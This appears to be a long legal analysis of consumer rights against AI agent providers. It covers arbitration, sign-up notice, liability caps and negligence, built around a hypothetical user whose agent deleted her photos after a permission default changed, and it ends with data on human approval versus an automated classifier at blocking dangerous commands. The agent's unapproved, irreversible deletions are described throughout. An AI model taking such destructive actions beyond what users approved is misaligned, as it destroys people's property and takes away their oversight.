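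In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test strictly. A customer sued ClassPass, which sells access to fitness classes, for restarting charges it had suspended during the pandemic. The customer had gone through several sign-up screens with links to the terms. One screen's notice treated "signing up" as agreement, but the button read "Continue". The court held that a user could press it without understanding that this created a contract, so it refused to compel arbitration. One judge dissented, warning that the decision would make websites' terms unpredictable.

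Two rulings from 2026 apply *Chabolla* to the sign-up screen for Grok, which xAI operated at the time. Each plaintiff had created an account on a black page with four sign-up buttons and, at the very bottom, a notice about the terms in small grey and white type.

In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case, the company wanted to move the suit to Texas. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on August 13 because the plaintiff had not agreed to the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. The words "Already have an account? Sign in" appeared immediately below the buttons on the page. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* explains that the judge thought a new customer would see that this line did not apply to them and stop reading before reaching the notice of the terms. A similar notice on the chat page also failed because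 it was far below the box where users type.

*Rose v. SpaceXAI* concerned arbitration directly. Devin Rose opened a free account in March 2025 and later paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, which Rose says renewed three times without clear warning. On October 22, 2026, Judge Noël Wise adopted the reasoning in *Skaggs* and refused to compel arbitration. The judge wrote that Rose "had no reason to continue reading" after pressing the button to sign up by email. The judge accepted that a person who opens an account expects some terms to apply, but xAI lost because of where it put the notice and because the page never asked users to acknowledge it.

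Goldman (2026), a law professor, notes in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* another possible flaw that the judge did not need to address. Under the notice, users agreed by "continuing", but the buttons read "Sign up with" followed by a method, a mismatch much like ClassPass's. Goldman also thinks the earlier cases support the ruling less clearly than the judge suggested. If xAI appeals, the case could stall, because *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) requires a federal trial court to pause while an appeals court decides whether a dispute belongs in arbitration.

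Ruth's most important evidence is the screen she saw ten months ago. She should look for screenshots in an internet archive and ask the provider for its record. It also matters that she signed up on her laptop, because the judge in *Rose* observed that a notice at the edge of a computer screen is easier to miss than the same notice on a phone. The provider may also rely on a later screen, such as the payment page or a pop-up. If any of these screens made her tick a box beside a link to the terms, she will probably lose this argument.

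A sign-up screen that gives poor notice of the terms can help a whole class, since thousands of customers saw the same page. But customers who signed up by phone, or through a different button, may have had better notice. The provider could use those differences to split or shrink the class.

If no contract exists, the provider loses its arbitration clause and its liability cap, but Ruth may lose any promise the terms contained. She could still rely on tort law and consumer protection statutes.

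### Conflicting contracts and who decides

Many arbitration agreements contain a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the agreement is valid and covers the dispute. Courts generally enforce these clauses. OpenAI's terms, unusually, leave disputes about enforceability and the validity of the class waiver to the courts in San Francisco. Under such terms, Ruth could take most of her objections to a judge.

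A delegation clause is much less effective if the user has accepted two contracts that conflict. In *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), customers of a cryptocurrency exchange had accepted a user agreement that sent every dispute, including disputes about arbitration, to an arbitrator. Some of them later entered a sweepstakes whose rules sent disputes to California courts. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a court, not an arbitrator, must decide which contract controls, because it was unclear whether the customers had agreed to let an arbitrator decide.

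Consumers of AI agents often accept several documents, such as general terms, terms for a test feature and the rules of an app store. Someone who joined Cursor before August 2026 may have agreed first to arbitration and later to litigate in Texas courts. Under *Suski*, a judge would decide which agreement applies. SpaceXSI tries to settle such conflicts in advance by giving its Texas clause priority over any other agreement, but that works only if the user accepted the clause.

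A similar question arises when a user sues a company other than the one whose terms they accepted. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California refused in September 2026 to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. A company that isn't a party to the contract can normally enforce its arbitration clause only if the contract gives it that right or the customer's claim depends on the contract. If Ruth's provider licensed its model from another developer, she would need to check whether the provider's terms extend the clause to suppliers. SpaceXSI's terms extend it to affiliates.

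### Unfair clauses

A court can also refuse to enforce an arbitration clause because it is unconscionable, meaning unfair in both the way the company imposed it and what it requires. California's courts weigh the two together, so a claimant challenging a very harsh clause needs less evidence of pressure or surprise. The Federal Arbitration Act permits this defence because the defence applies to all contracts. After *Concepcion*, however, a claimant has to object to something other than the clause's class-action waiver.

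In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce either the arbitration clause or the delegation clause in the terms of Ticketmaster, a Live Nation company. The court cited several problems. Ticketmaster required ticket buyers to use a new arbitration provider with special rules for large groups of claims, under which a few test cases could decide issues for later claimants who had taken no part in them. Claimants had no right to demand evidence from the company, and the rules on appeals favoured Ticketmaster. The company had also applied the change to purchases people had already made.

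OpenAI's clause is milder. Hearings take place by video if possible, and otherwise usually in the user's county or at an agreed place. OpenAI will not ask for its legal fees unless the claim is frivolous. The terms group similar claims if 25 or more people with the same lawyers file within 90 days, but each group gets its own hearing. The right to opt out also helps OpenAI, because courts are less likely to find that a customer was pressured if they could have refused the clause and kept the service. Ruth would probably lose an unconscionability argument against terms like these.

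She would have a better chance against SpaceXSI's fallback clause, which requires a hearing in Tarrant County before a retired federal judge. Each side normally pays its own costs, and the arbitrator cannot issue an injunction. For a Californian with a $1,100 claim, travel and fees could cost more than the claim is worth. California's SB 940, in force since 2025, also lets consumers void a contract term that requires them to pursue claims arising in California outside the state, although federal law may override the statute when the term concerns arbitration.

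If a judge finds one part of a clause unfair, the company will ask the judge to remove that part and enforce the rest. OpenAI's terms allow this unless removing the part would allow a class action or class arbitration, in which case the entire dispute resolution section becomes unenforceable. OpenAI would then face a class action in court, which it evidently prefers to a class arbitration with little right of appeal.

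An arbitration clause can also be unfair because it covers too many kinds of dispute. In 2024 Disney argued that a man whose wife had died after a meal at a Florida resort had to arbitrate his claim, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after public criticism. California legislators responded with SB 82, a 2025 bill to limit such clauses to disputes about the product the contract was for. A claimant should check whether and when the bill became law before citing it. It would not help Ruth in any case, because her dispute is about the product she subscribed to. It could help a person whose agent bought a faulty appliance from a company whose music app that person had once tried.

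### Public injunctions

In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a contract must leave consumers some forum, whether court or arbitration, in which to seek a public injunction. Such an injunction mainly protects the general public from future harm, for example by stopping a misleading advertisement. An order that mainly benefits the claimant, or a group of existing customers, does not qualify. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that the Federal Arbitration Act does not override the *McGill* rule, but it has since read the rule narrowly.

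Ruth could ask a court to stop the provider from advertising that its agent always asks before deleting files. Such an order would protect future buyers and probably count as public relief. An order to restore the old default on existing subscribers' laptops would be harder to justify as public relief, because it would benefit a defined group of customers.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote the terms with *McGill* in mind. A user keeps the right to seek a public injunction in court but can exercise it only once arbitration of the underlying claim is complete, and would need to win the arbitration or at least leave the issue open. SpaceXSI's fallback clause bars representative actions and forbids the arbitrator from granting any injunction, so it is more exposed to a *McGill* challenge if California law applies.

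The rule also has limited practical value for Ruth. An injunction would not repay her $900, and she would do better to seek one in state court, since the federal court in *Thele v. Google* refused to consider one.

### Terms changed after the loss

Companies can rewrite their terms after a dispute begins. OpenAI's clause covers claims regardless of when they arose, "even if it was before these Terms existed". SpaceXSI's applies to pending and future disputes, whenever the conduct occurred. X added similar wording in January 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Many terms also treat continued use as acceptance of the new terms. Anthropic reserves the right to update its terms in this way, so it could add an arbitration clause.

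The user still has to receive notice. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a telephone company could not bind an existing customer by posting new terms on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. California courts are also reluctant to apply a revised arbitration clause to a claim that had already arisen and that the company knew about.

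In August 2026, another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, went further in *Trimble v. Entrata*. The case concerned an online rent-payment service whose terms bound visitors to whatever version was in effect on the day of their visit. Tenants had ticked a box to accept the terms, but the court found the company's promise to arbitrate illusory because the company could change it at any time without notice. One judge dissented. The ruling applies Maryland law, so a California court need not follow it. OpenAI's terms would also be easier to defend against the same argument because they promise at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users.

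A user who carelessly clicks through a notice of updated terms could lose the right to sue at home. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, decided on October 15, 2026, a federal judge in New York moved a user's case to Texas. Chen had clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about updated terms, and the judge treated the pop-up as sufficient notice. Goldman doubts that clicking the button signalled acceptance, because nothing on the pop-up said it did. The decision is weak support for other companies, since Chen had no lawyer and did not dispute having clicked.

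While Ruth keeps her account open to preserve the provider's records, she should avoid using the agent and save any new notice before clicking through it. If new terms arrive, she can opt out where possible and tell the provider in writing that she rejects them for the existing dispute. Clicking "Got it" on the separate notice about the automated check doesn't mean that she accepted an arbitration clause.

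### Terms that the agent accepted

Agents that browse the web can accept terms for their users by creating an account, ticking a box to complete a purchase, or closing a pop-up that blocks the page. The user may never learn that there were any terms. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* treats the law on such transactions as unsettled.

Existing statutes favour the company more than users might expect. California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software acting for the parties to form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by software, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Users therefore cannot escape the terms merely because they did not know them. The dispute will usually be about whether the user authorised the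 agent to accept the terms.

A user who asks an agent to open an account with a particular shop has probably authorised it to accept the shop's ordinary terms, because nobody can open the account without them, but a user who asks for a price comparison has not obviously authorised any contract. The user can also approve the contract afterwards, for example by keeping the goods. If the agent displayed the terms and the user approved the click, the company can treat that approval as the user's own acceptance. If the agent's permission mode did not require approval, the company has to rely on the original instruction.

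Companies can point to cases in which someone other than the account holder accepted the terms. Proskauer reports that in 2020 a federal court in North Carolina sent a proposed class action against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, to individual arbitration, although a minor had accepted the terms. The case suggests that judges may be unsympathetic to account holders who let someone else use their accounts, though the comparison with an AI agent is imperfect because a child can at least understand that a contract is on offer.

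The *Chabolla* test is also hard to apply to agents, because it depends on whether a reasonable person would notice the terms. An agent that reads the page's underlying text processes small grey print as easily as a headline, so a company might argue that its notice was clear to the agent. The user can reply that the test protects people, and that a notice too obscure for a human reader is still inadequate when an agent reads it.

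If Ruth's agent closed a pop-up announcing her provider's new arbitration clause, she would have a particularly strong reply to any claim that she had accepted it. Under agency law, someone who acts for one party cannot normally also serve the other party in the same transaction unless both know and consent. The provider designed and controls the agent, so it could hardly claim that its own software accepted its terms on her behalf. The log that proves the deletion might also show whether Ruth or the agent closed the pop-up.

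### Is arbitration cheaper and faster?

Companies defend arbitration as better for people with small claims. It involves no jury, little exchange of documents and often no travel, and under consumer rules the company usually pays most of the arbitrator's fee. In *Concepcion*, AT&T had promised at least $7,500 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer, and the trial court thought the Concepcions might do better under that clause than in a class action. OpenAI's terms do not include a minimum payment of this kind.

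The most thorough data come from a 2015 US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of financial products such as credit cards and payday loans. Both sides cite it. Arbitrations that reached a decision typically took months, while class actions that settled took nearly two years on average. Consumers won relief on their own claims in 32 of the 341 disputes from 2010 and 2011 that arbitrators are known to have decided. Those 32 received a total of $172,433 in damages, or about $5,400 each. In class settlements, about 34 million people were due $1.1 billion, or roughly $32 each. A company can fairly argue that a consumer who wins in arbitration gets far more than a typical class member.

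The same figures support the opposite conclusion, because so few people arbitrated. Consumers brought only about 400 cases a year across all the markets studied, and about 25 of those involved claims of $1,000 or less. Class settlements reached over a million times as many people as won in arbitration. The $5,400 average comes from people whose claims were large enough to pursue, so it is a poor guide to what someone with a small loss can expect. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has published studies in which consumers win more often and more quickly in arbitration than in court. But these studies compare different kinds of cases, and most people with small losses appear in neither group.

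The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that class-action waivers mostly prevented claims, and in 2017 it prohibited such waivers in many financial contracts. The rule would not have covered AI agents, and Congress repealed it before companies had to comply.

These data are over a decade old and concern other products, but they fit Ruth's position. If she is determined and well organised, an arbitrator might award her the full $1,100 within a few months, more than she could expect from most class settlements. The other 4,999 customers in the earlier example would probably never file, so the provider would keep most of the $5.5 million.

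## Liability caps, disclaimers and clauses that make users responsible

An arbitrator or judge who accepts every part of Ruth's case may still award her only $120, because most providers cap their liability in their terms. The same terms usually make the user responsible for what the agent does. California law sometimes overrides these clauses, depending mostly on how badly the provider behaved and which legal theory the claimant uses.

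### Who answers for the agent's acts

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, contain a section on Dots, the company's personal agents, and "related agentic features". Users are "responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does.

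Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Actions", defined as what the service does on a user's behalf, such as software manipulation or data processing. Users also acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they should not rely on Actions without independent confirmation. Since October 9, 2026, X has held its users responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

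Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought in 2026, has the strictest wording. Its new terms, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*, make users "solely responsible" for their agents and for "any actions or omissions" of those agents. Meta has a better justification than the other companies, because people bring their own agents to Moltbook, often built with somebody else's software. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make users responsible for software that the companies design themselves and can change quickly.

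A clause that makes the user responsible does not necessarily release the provider. In California, a company that wants to escape liability for its own negligence has to say so clearly, and courts read unclear wording against the company that drafted it. OpenAI's clause on Dots does not rule out that both the user and OpenAI are responsible. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI makes users "solely responsible" for what they do through connected apps, so a claimant could argue that the section on agents, which omits "solely", does not place all responsibility on the user.

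The duty of oversight poses a greater risk to Ruth. Her provider could argue that a person who asks an agent to free up space should expect deletions and stay to watch. Ruth would answer that the new default removed her means of reviewing them, and contract law generally doesn't let a party rely on the other side's failure if it caused that failure. The provider would point out that she could have restored the old setting, but that argument is weak if nobody told her it had changed.

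Anthropic's terms also allow automatic software updates without advance notice and exclude liability for any change to the services. If Ruth's provider used the same wording, it would argue that the clause covers the new default. She could reply that she is suing over the deletion, and that the provider's right to change its product does not include a right to damage her files.

### Disclaimers, exclusions, caps and indemnities

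In many sales, the law implies a promise that the product is of ordinary quality, and a warranty disclaimer such as "as is" usually cancels it. OpenAI also refuses to promise that a user's content will be "secure or not lost or altered". A disclaimer defeats a claim that the provider broke a promise, but not, by itself, a claim that the provider was careless.

A clause that excludes consequential loss prevents customers from claiming for losses that depend on their own circumstances, such as the profit a shop loses while its website is down. It does not exclude direct loss, which is what any customer would suffer from the breach, typically the gap between the service they paid for and the service they got.

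A liability cap sets a maximum for whatever the exclusion leaves.

An indemnity makes the user pay the provider, usually after a third party has sued the provider over something the user did. OpenAI asks for one only from businesses. Anthropic also asks for one from consumers, covering Anthropic's reasonable legal fees and any claim related to the user's use of Actions. Anthropic caps its own liability to the user but not the user's liability under the indemnity. Suppose Ruth's agent had also erased her sister's files from a shared folder and the sister sued the provider. Under terms like Anthropic's, the provider could try to make Ruth pay. The attempt might well fail, because California courts read indemnities narrowly when the company's own negligence caused the loss, but the threat could still discourage a family from complaining.

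### The arithmetic

The large providers' caps follow a common pattern. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* reproduces X's clause as it stood in May 2026, and the site's later summary suggests that the October terms kept a similar limit. Fortnow, a computer scientist, and Kim, a contracts scholar, read Google's general terms in 2023 and give the figure for its cap in a book chapter in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*.

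| Provider | Losses excluded | Cap | Ruth's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All damages, including direct loss | Greater of $100 or six months' fees | $120 |
| X | Indirect loss, and any loss of data | Greater of $100 or six months' fees | $120 |
| OpenAI | Indirect loss, including loss of data | Greater of $100 or twelve months' fees | $200 |
| Google (2023) | Lost profits, revenue and savings, among others | Greater of $200 or fees paid | $200 |

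At $20 a month, six months' fees come to $120, which is more than $100, so a six-month cap limits Ruth to $120. A twelve-month cap counts all ten of her payments and limits her to $200. Those amounts are 13% and 22% of the recovery firm's $900 bill. Any refund of her $200 in fees would probably count toward the same cap, so she could not add it on top.

If 5,000 customers had the same loss, the caps would cut their combined claim from $5.5 million to $600,000 or $1 million. A customer who had paid $200 a month for six months would have a cap of $1,200, enough to cover Ruth's entire loss. The cap depends on the plan's price, although an agent on a cheap plan can delete just as many files.

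The exclusion could hurt Ruth more than the cap, because it might reduce the $900 to nothing. Her provider would call the bill a consequence of lost data. If the wording is like OpenAI's, she could reasonably reply that it excludes lost data only when the loss is indirect, because it excludes "indirect" and similar damages, "including" those for loss of data. When an agent deletes a folder, the loss of that folder is direct. X's wording is harder to argue against because it excludes "any loss of data" separately.

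Anthropic's first clause excludes even direct damages, so if a court applied it literally, the cap in the second clause would have nothing to limit. A judge would probably treat the cap as the maximum, because otherwise a subscriber could recover no damages even if Anthropic took the money and provided no service.

Anthropic's liability cap expressly mentions negligence. OpenAI's cap limits the company's "aggregate liability under these terms" without mentioning negligence, so a user could argue that it applies only to contract claims. OpenAI would reply that its terms cover everything to do with the service. The user's argument has a fair chance of succeeding because California requires clear wording in such clauses.

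Companies can also limit claims by shortening the deadline for filing them. According to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, X now allows one year for federal claims and two years and a day for state claims. A user who spends a year trying to negotiate a refund may therefore lose the right to bring federal claims.

### Wilful injury and broken statutes

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code is the main limit on all these clauses. It invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury to another's person or property, or a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent" (At the Lectern, *Contractually limiting damages for willful injury is not allowed*, 2025). Companies used to argue that a cap was safe because it limits responsibility without removing it.

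The California Supreme Court rejected that argument on April 24, 2025. A food company had accused its manufacturer of copying its barbecue sauce to sell to the same retailer, and the manufacturer relied on a clause that excluded lost profits. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. Vanlaw Food Products, Inc.*, Justice Liu (2025) held for a unanimous court that section 1668 invalidates clauses that limit damages for wilful injury, as well as clauses that release a party from all liability for it.

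Ruth would struggle to use this ruling. Steptoe's *State Supreme Court year in review* notes that the court did not decide what counts as wilful injury and only assumed that the food company had alleged it. Ruth could argue that a provider acts wilfully if it knows a new default will erase some customers' files. But carmakers also know that some of their customers will crash, and nobody says they injure those people on purpose.

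A deliberate breach of contract doesn't by itself defeat a liability cap either. Justia's *California Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* explains that companies may still limit liability for a pure breach of contract if they violated no independent duty. If Ruth's provider had promised always to ask before deleting files and then knowingly dropped that protection, the cap would probably still apply to her contract claim. To avoid the cap, she would need to show that the provider also broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as the duty not to deceive customers.

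The words "violation of law" are more useful to her. In a second 2025 case, a cyclist who had signed a release before a charity training ride hit a pothole and sued the city of Oakland. Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, reports that the California Supreme Court found it important that the cyclist relied on a specific statutory duty. The court also held that "violation of law" does not include the common law, the rules developed by judges, such as ordinary negligence. Justice Kruger added in a concurrence that section 1668 does not void a release just because a statute plays some part in the claim.

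Ruth's choice of legal theory can therefore change her recovery by several hundred dollars. A cap may limit her ordinary negligence claim to $120. A claim for damages under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act should avoid the cap because that statute bans waivers, but she would have to prove a deceptive practice, and the provider might argue that the act doesn't cover software.

Strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, may also fall outside the cap. California courts have long refused to let sellers disclaim it against ordinary consumers. Ruth would first have to show that the agent is a product and that her photos are property.

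Users also keep some rights over purchases even if the terms say otherwise. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 states, customers can reverse a mistaken transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies this rule to agents that buy things and stresses that companies cannot contract out of it. Card and bank rules can also override the terms, but none of these rights helps a user whose agent deleted files.

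### Could a risky default be gross negligence?

Gross negligence falls between ordinary carelessness and wilful harm. The California Supreme Court considered it in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with developmental disabilities, drowned at a city summer camp. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for "any negligent act". The court held that such a form cannot release the organiser of a sports or recreation programme from liability for future gross negligence. It left in place the lower court's view that the release was valid for ordinary negligence.

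Courts define gross negligence as a "want of even scant care" or "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct", according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Pleading and proving gross negligence in light of City of Santa Barbara*. Shipping a default that lets an agent delete files without the user seeing it might meet either definition, depending on what the provider knew and what it did about the danger.

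Ruth would first argue that the provider knew of the risk. By the time of her loss, newspapers had reported several cases in which agents erased drives, photos and databases. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions that even a Meta employee, Summer Yue, had lost data to an agent. The provider also had cheap alternatives. It could have kept its earlier default, had the agent ask only before deletions, or had it move files to the recycle bin. And it imposed the change on people who had signed up under a safer setting. If the provider's internal tests showed that its automated check regularly let through commands to delete personal folders, a jury could find an extreme departure from ordinary care.

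The provider would first argue that it took some care by building a second AI model to stop destructive commands, even if that model failed. It would add that asking for approval is a weak safeguard because, as executives at Meta told Axios, people who must approve every small action start to do so by reflex. The provider could also show that competitors use similar defaults, which makes it hard to call its own an extreme departure.

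The provider probably wins this argument if it tested the check, had reasonable grounds to think it was at least as safe as user approval, and told customers about the switch. Reflexive approval is a good reason to ask less often about harmless steps, but a much weaker reason to stop asking before an irreversible deletion. Meta's own design follows this distinction. Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has already authorised them.

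A provider would face a serious risk of liability if it removed the approval step and put nothing in its place, or if it ignored its engineers' warnings. In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* (Barry), the Cambridge researcher Mark Khater predicts that courts will eventually focus on what the provider knew about the system's limitations and when. Ruth has no access to those facts at the start, so she would need the provider's test results, incident reports and internal messages about the change, which are easier to obtain in court than in arbitration.

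A defendant that took some care can still be found grossly negligent. In the Santa Barbara case, the city had assigned a counsellor to watch Katie in the pool, but the courts still left the question of gross negligence for trial. Because that question usually depends on disputed facts, a well-supported allegation can keep a case going long enough for the parties to settle.

It is also unclear whether the 2007 rule covers software. Barry says liability for gross negligence cannot be waived on either side of the Atlantic, but the California decision concerned recreation. National Sea Grant Law Center's *City's Liability Waiver Invalid* summarises the court's reasoning that an organiser who can escape liability for gross negligence has little incentive to take even minimal care, which is just as true of a software company. The provider could answer that a drowned child and a lost photo album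 call for different rules, and that its cap leaves some liability in place whereas the mother's form left none. *New England Country Foods* weakens the second argument, though that 2025 ruling concerned only wilful injury.

### Unconscionable limits and the law of sales

A claimant who can't prove gross negligence can still argue that the cap is unconscionable. Ruth could not negotiate the terms, and unlike an arbitration clause, the cap has no opt-out. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California appeals court refused to enforce a warranty disclaimer and an exclusion of consequential loss against a farming company that had bought an unsuitable tomato-sorting machine. The court thought it unreasonable to put the loss on the buyer when only the seller could have prevented it, and Ruth can argue much the same about a default that changed overnight.

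The case law on online services is less encouraging. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), another California appeals court enforced a liability clause against a user whose videos YouTube had deleted and then restored without their comments and view counts. But YouTube is free to its users, while Ruth paid for her agent. Fortnow and Kim observe that "as is" clauses are common for free and test versions but much less so for paid products. Even so, a judge may not find a cap shocking when nearly every provider uses one.

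If the agent counts as goods, Ruth gains some protection from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that every state has adopted in large part. Under the code, a seller's factual statement about a product can become an express warranty even if the buyer did not specifically rely on it. Sellers cannot disclaim express warranties, and a disclaimer of the implied promise of ordinary quality must be conspicuous, which is why so many terms of service use capital letters. A product page stating that the agent always asks before deleting files could therefore bind the provider despite its "as is" clause. But Fortnow and Kim warn that customers may struggle to prove such a warranty if the terms also include a clause declaring them the entire agreement.

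The code also restricts limits on damages. California's version presumes that an exclusion of consequential loss is invalid if consumer goods injure a person and valid if the loss is commercial. Ruth's photos fall into neither category, so she would have to persuade the judge that the exclusion is invalid without help from a presumption. A warranty doesn't remove the cap, so she could prove that the provider broke its promise to ask first and still collect only $120.

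Her bigger difficulty is that the code covers only goods, which it defines as movable things. Fortnow and Kim conclude that a car or robot with built-in AI qualifies but standalone AI software does not. When a contract mixes goods and services, most courts ask which part predominates. Some courts apply the code by analogy to deals it does not strictly cover. Another obstacle is that many providers license their software instead of selling it. A monthly subscription to an agent that depends on the provider's servers looks more like a service, so Ruth should not build her case on the code.

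The same problem limits two statutes that are stricter with sellers. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act restricts a company's ability to disclaim implied warranties. California's Song-Beverly Act requires anyone selling consumer goods "as is" to inform the buyer before the sale, in a conspicuous notice attached to the goods, that the buyer takes the entire risk and will pay for all repairs. A link to the terms at the bottom of a sign-up page would hardly satisfy that rule. Both acts could help someone whose agent came built into a smart speaker or a household robot.

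### Kim's framework and the argument about price

In their joint chapter, Fortnow and Kim argue that courts should not treat standard terms for AI products as contracts and should enforce only the parts that license the software and govern its use. They call the present system a "contracts trap", in which companies remove legal protections through terms that hardly anyone reads.

*Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* (Kim, 2026) proposes a test for courts. A court would first ask whether a term asserts the company's rights in its own property or reduces rights that the other party already has. It would then identify the nature and cause of the harm. If the user was harmed, terms that assert the company's property rights would apply. If a third party was harmed, the company would be strictly liable, regardless of what terms the user had accepted.

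Under this approach, a rule against running an agent without checks outside an isolated environment would probably count as a legitimate condition of use, and a user who ignored it could lose the case. A $120 cap should not bind Ruth, because it does not concern the provider's property and only reduces her existing right to compensation. Kim's test would also stop providers from relying on "you are responsible for all Actions" against third parties. However, the test is an academic proposal that no reported decision has adopted, and some clauses would be hard to classify. For example, the duty of oversight that OpenAI imposes on users regulates how they use the product, but it also helps to shift the loss to them.

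Providers reply that low prices depend on limited liability. Anthropic calls its limits "essential" and says it would not offer the service on these terms without them. Jason Barnwell, a software company's chief legal officer, tells Barry that AI providers use the same basic contract structure that businesses have accepted from software vendors for decades. Khater objects that this structure assumes the operator of a tool controls the result, which is no longer true when an agent acts without a person reviewing each step.

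To test the price argument, suppose Ruth's provider has a million subscribers paying $20 a month, and 5,000 of them incur a $900 recovery bill each year. Paying every bill would cost $4.5 million a year, or about 38 cents per subscriber per month. The actual rate of loss is unknown, and legal costs and false claims would add to the total, but losses like Ruth's would have to be many times more common than assumed here to force a large price increase.

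A company, by contrast, could run its sales system through the same $20 plan and lose $2 million when an agent deletes its database. One such claim would use up the monthly fees of 100,000 subscribers, and careful customers would be paying for a business that kept no backup. The provider also cannot know in advance which subscribers have that much at stake. The price argument is therefore a good reason to exclude lost business profits, but it gives very little support to a clause that leaves a consumer with most of a $900 repair bill.

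## Suing over an unsafe default: negligence and product defect

A strict product liability claim may avoid the $120 cap, and a negligence claim can succeed even if the agent is not legally a product, so Ruth should consider both. Under either theory, the parties will argue about whether the new default was unsafe, and the answer depends heavily on what they compare it with.

### What Ruth has to prove

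To win a negligence claim, Ruth must show that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited this rule as existing law when it considered a 2025 bill on harm caused by AI.

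Showing that the provider was careless is harder. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose again that the default leads to 5,000 recovery bills a year at $900 each, or $4.5 million. If sending deleted files to the recycle bin would prevent most of those bills and cost $1 million to build, a jury could find the provider careless for leaving that feature out. Anthropic left its 60-second timer out of the release notes, and a similar omission by Ruth's provider would also help her show carelessness.

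A design defect is a danger built into every copy of a product that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Defaults fit this definition well because everyone who leaves the settings alone gets the same defaults. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California claimants have been able to prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its dangers outweighed its benefits.

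The consumer expectations test suits Ruth's claim. Few people who ask for more disk space expect to lose their family photos for good, and for ten months her agent had asked before deleting anything. The provider would cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which reserves this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A judge might decide that jurors need expert testimony to understand an automated permission check, even though they would need little help to understand the loss of the photos.

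A failure-to-warn claim covers risks that the provider knew or could have known about and that ordinary users would not recognise. An adequate warning might have said that the new check sometimes lets destructive commands through and explained how to restore the old setting. Ruth would have to show that she would have acted on such a warning, for example by copying her photos first. If the notice did include this information and she dismissed it, her failure-to-warn claim would be very weak. Her design claim could survive, because a warning does not necessarily excuse a danger that the company could have removed cheaply.

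### The risk-utility test

Under the risk-utility test, a California jury weighs a design's benefits against how serious its dangers are and how likely they are to cause harm. The jury also considers whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users. Once Ruth shows that the design caused her loss, the provider must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

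Ruth's loss is serious to her but modest in money, and no one outside the company knows how likely such a loss is. The new default lets people leave the agent to work, which many of them want. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more code changes than others, though teams that adopt a new tool early may be more productive anyway. Because the benefit is real and the risk is uncertain, the case probably depends on which alternative design Ruth proposes. Her old default may be the wrong choice, even though it is the obvious one.

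### Anthropic's August 2026 change

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would use auto mode by default from August 14. Customers who had never chosen a permission mode would see a notice in the program. Those who had chosen one would keep it, though some would get a one-time prompt offering to switch them to auto mode. In October the company said auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps.

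Anthropic supported the decision with a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

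The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. The company counted harm as serious if it scored 7 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a live business database, for example, scored 7.

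| Measure | Approval by people | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped in the experiment | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Dangerous commands let through, per 1,000 | About 864 | About 110 |
| Effect of a longer session | About 17% stopped early on, about 5% after 50 or more prompts | No change |
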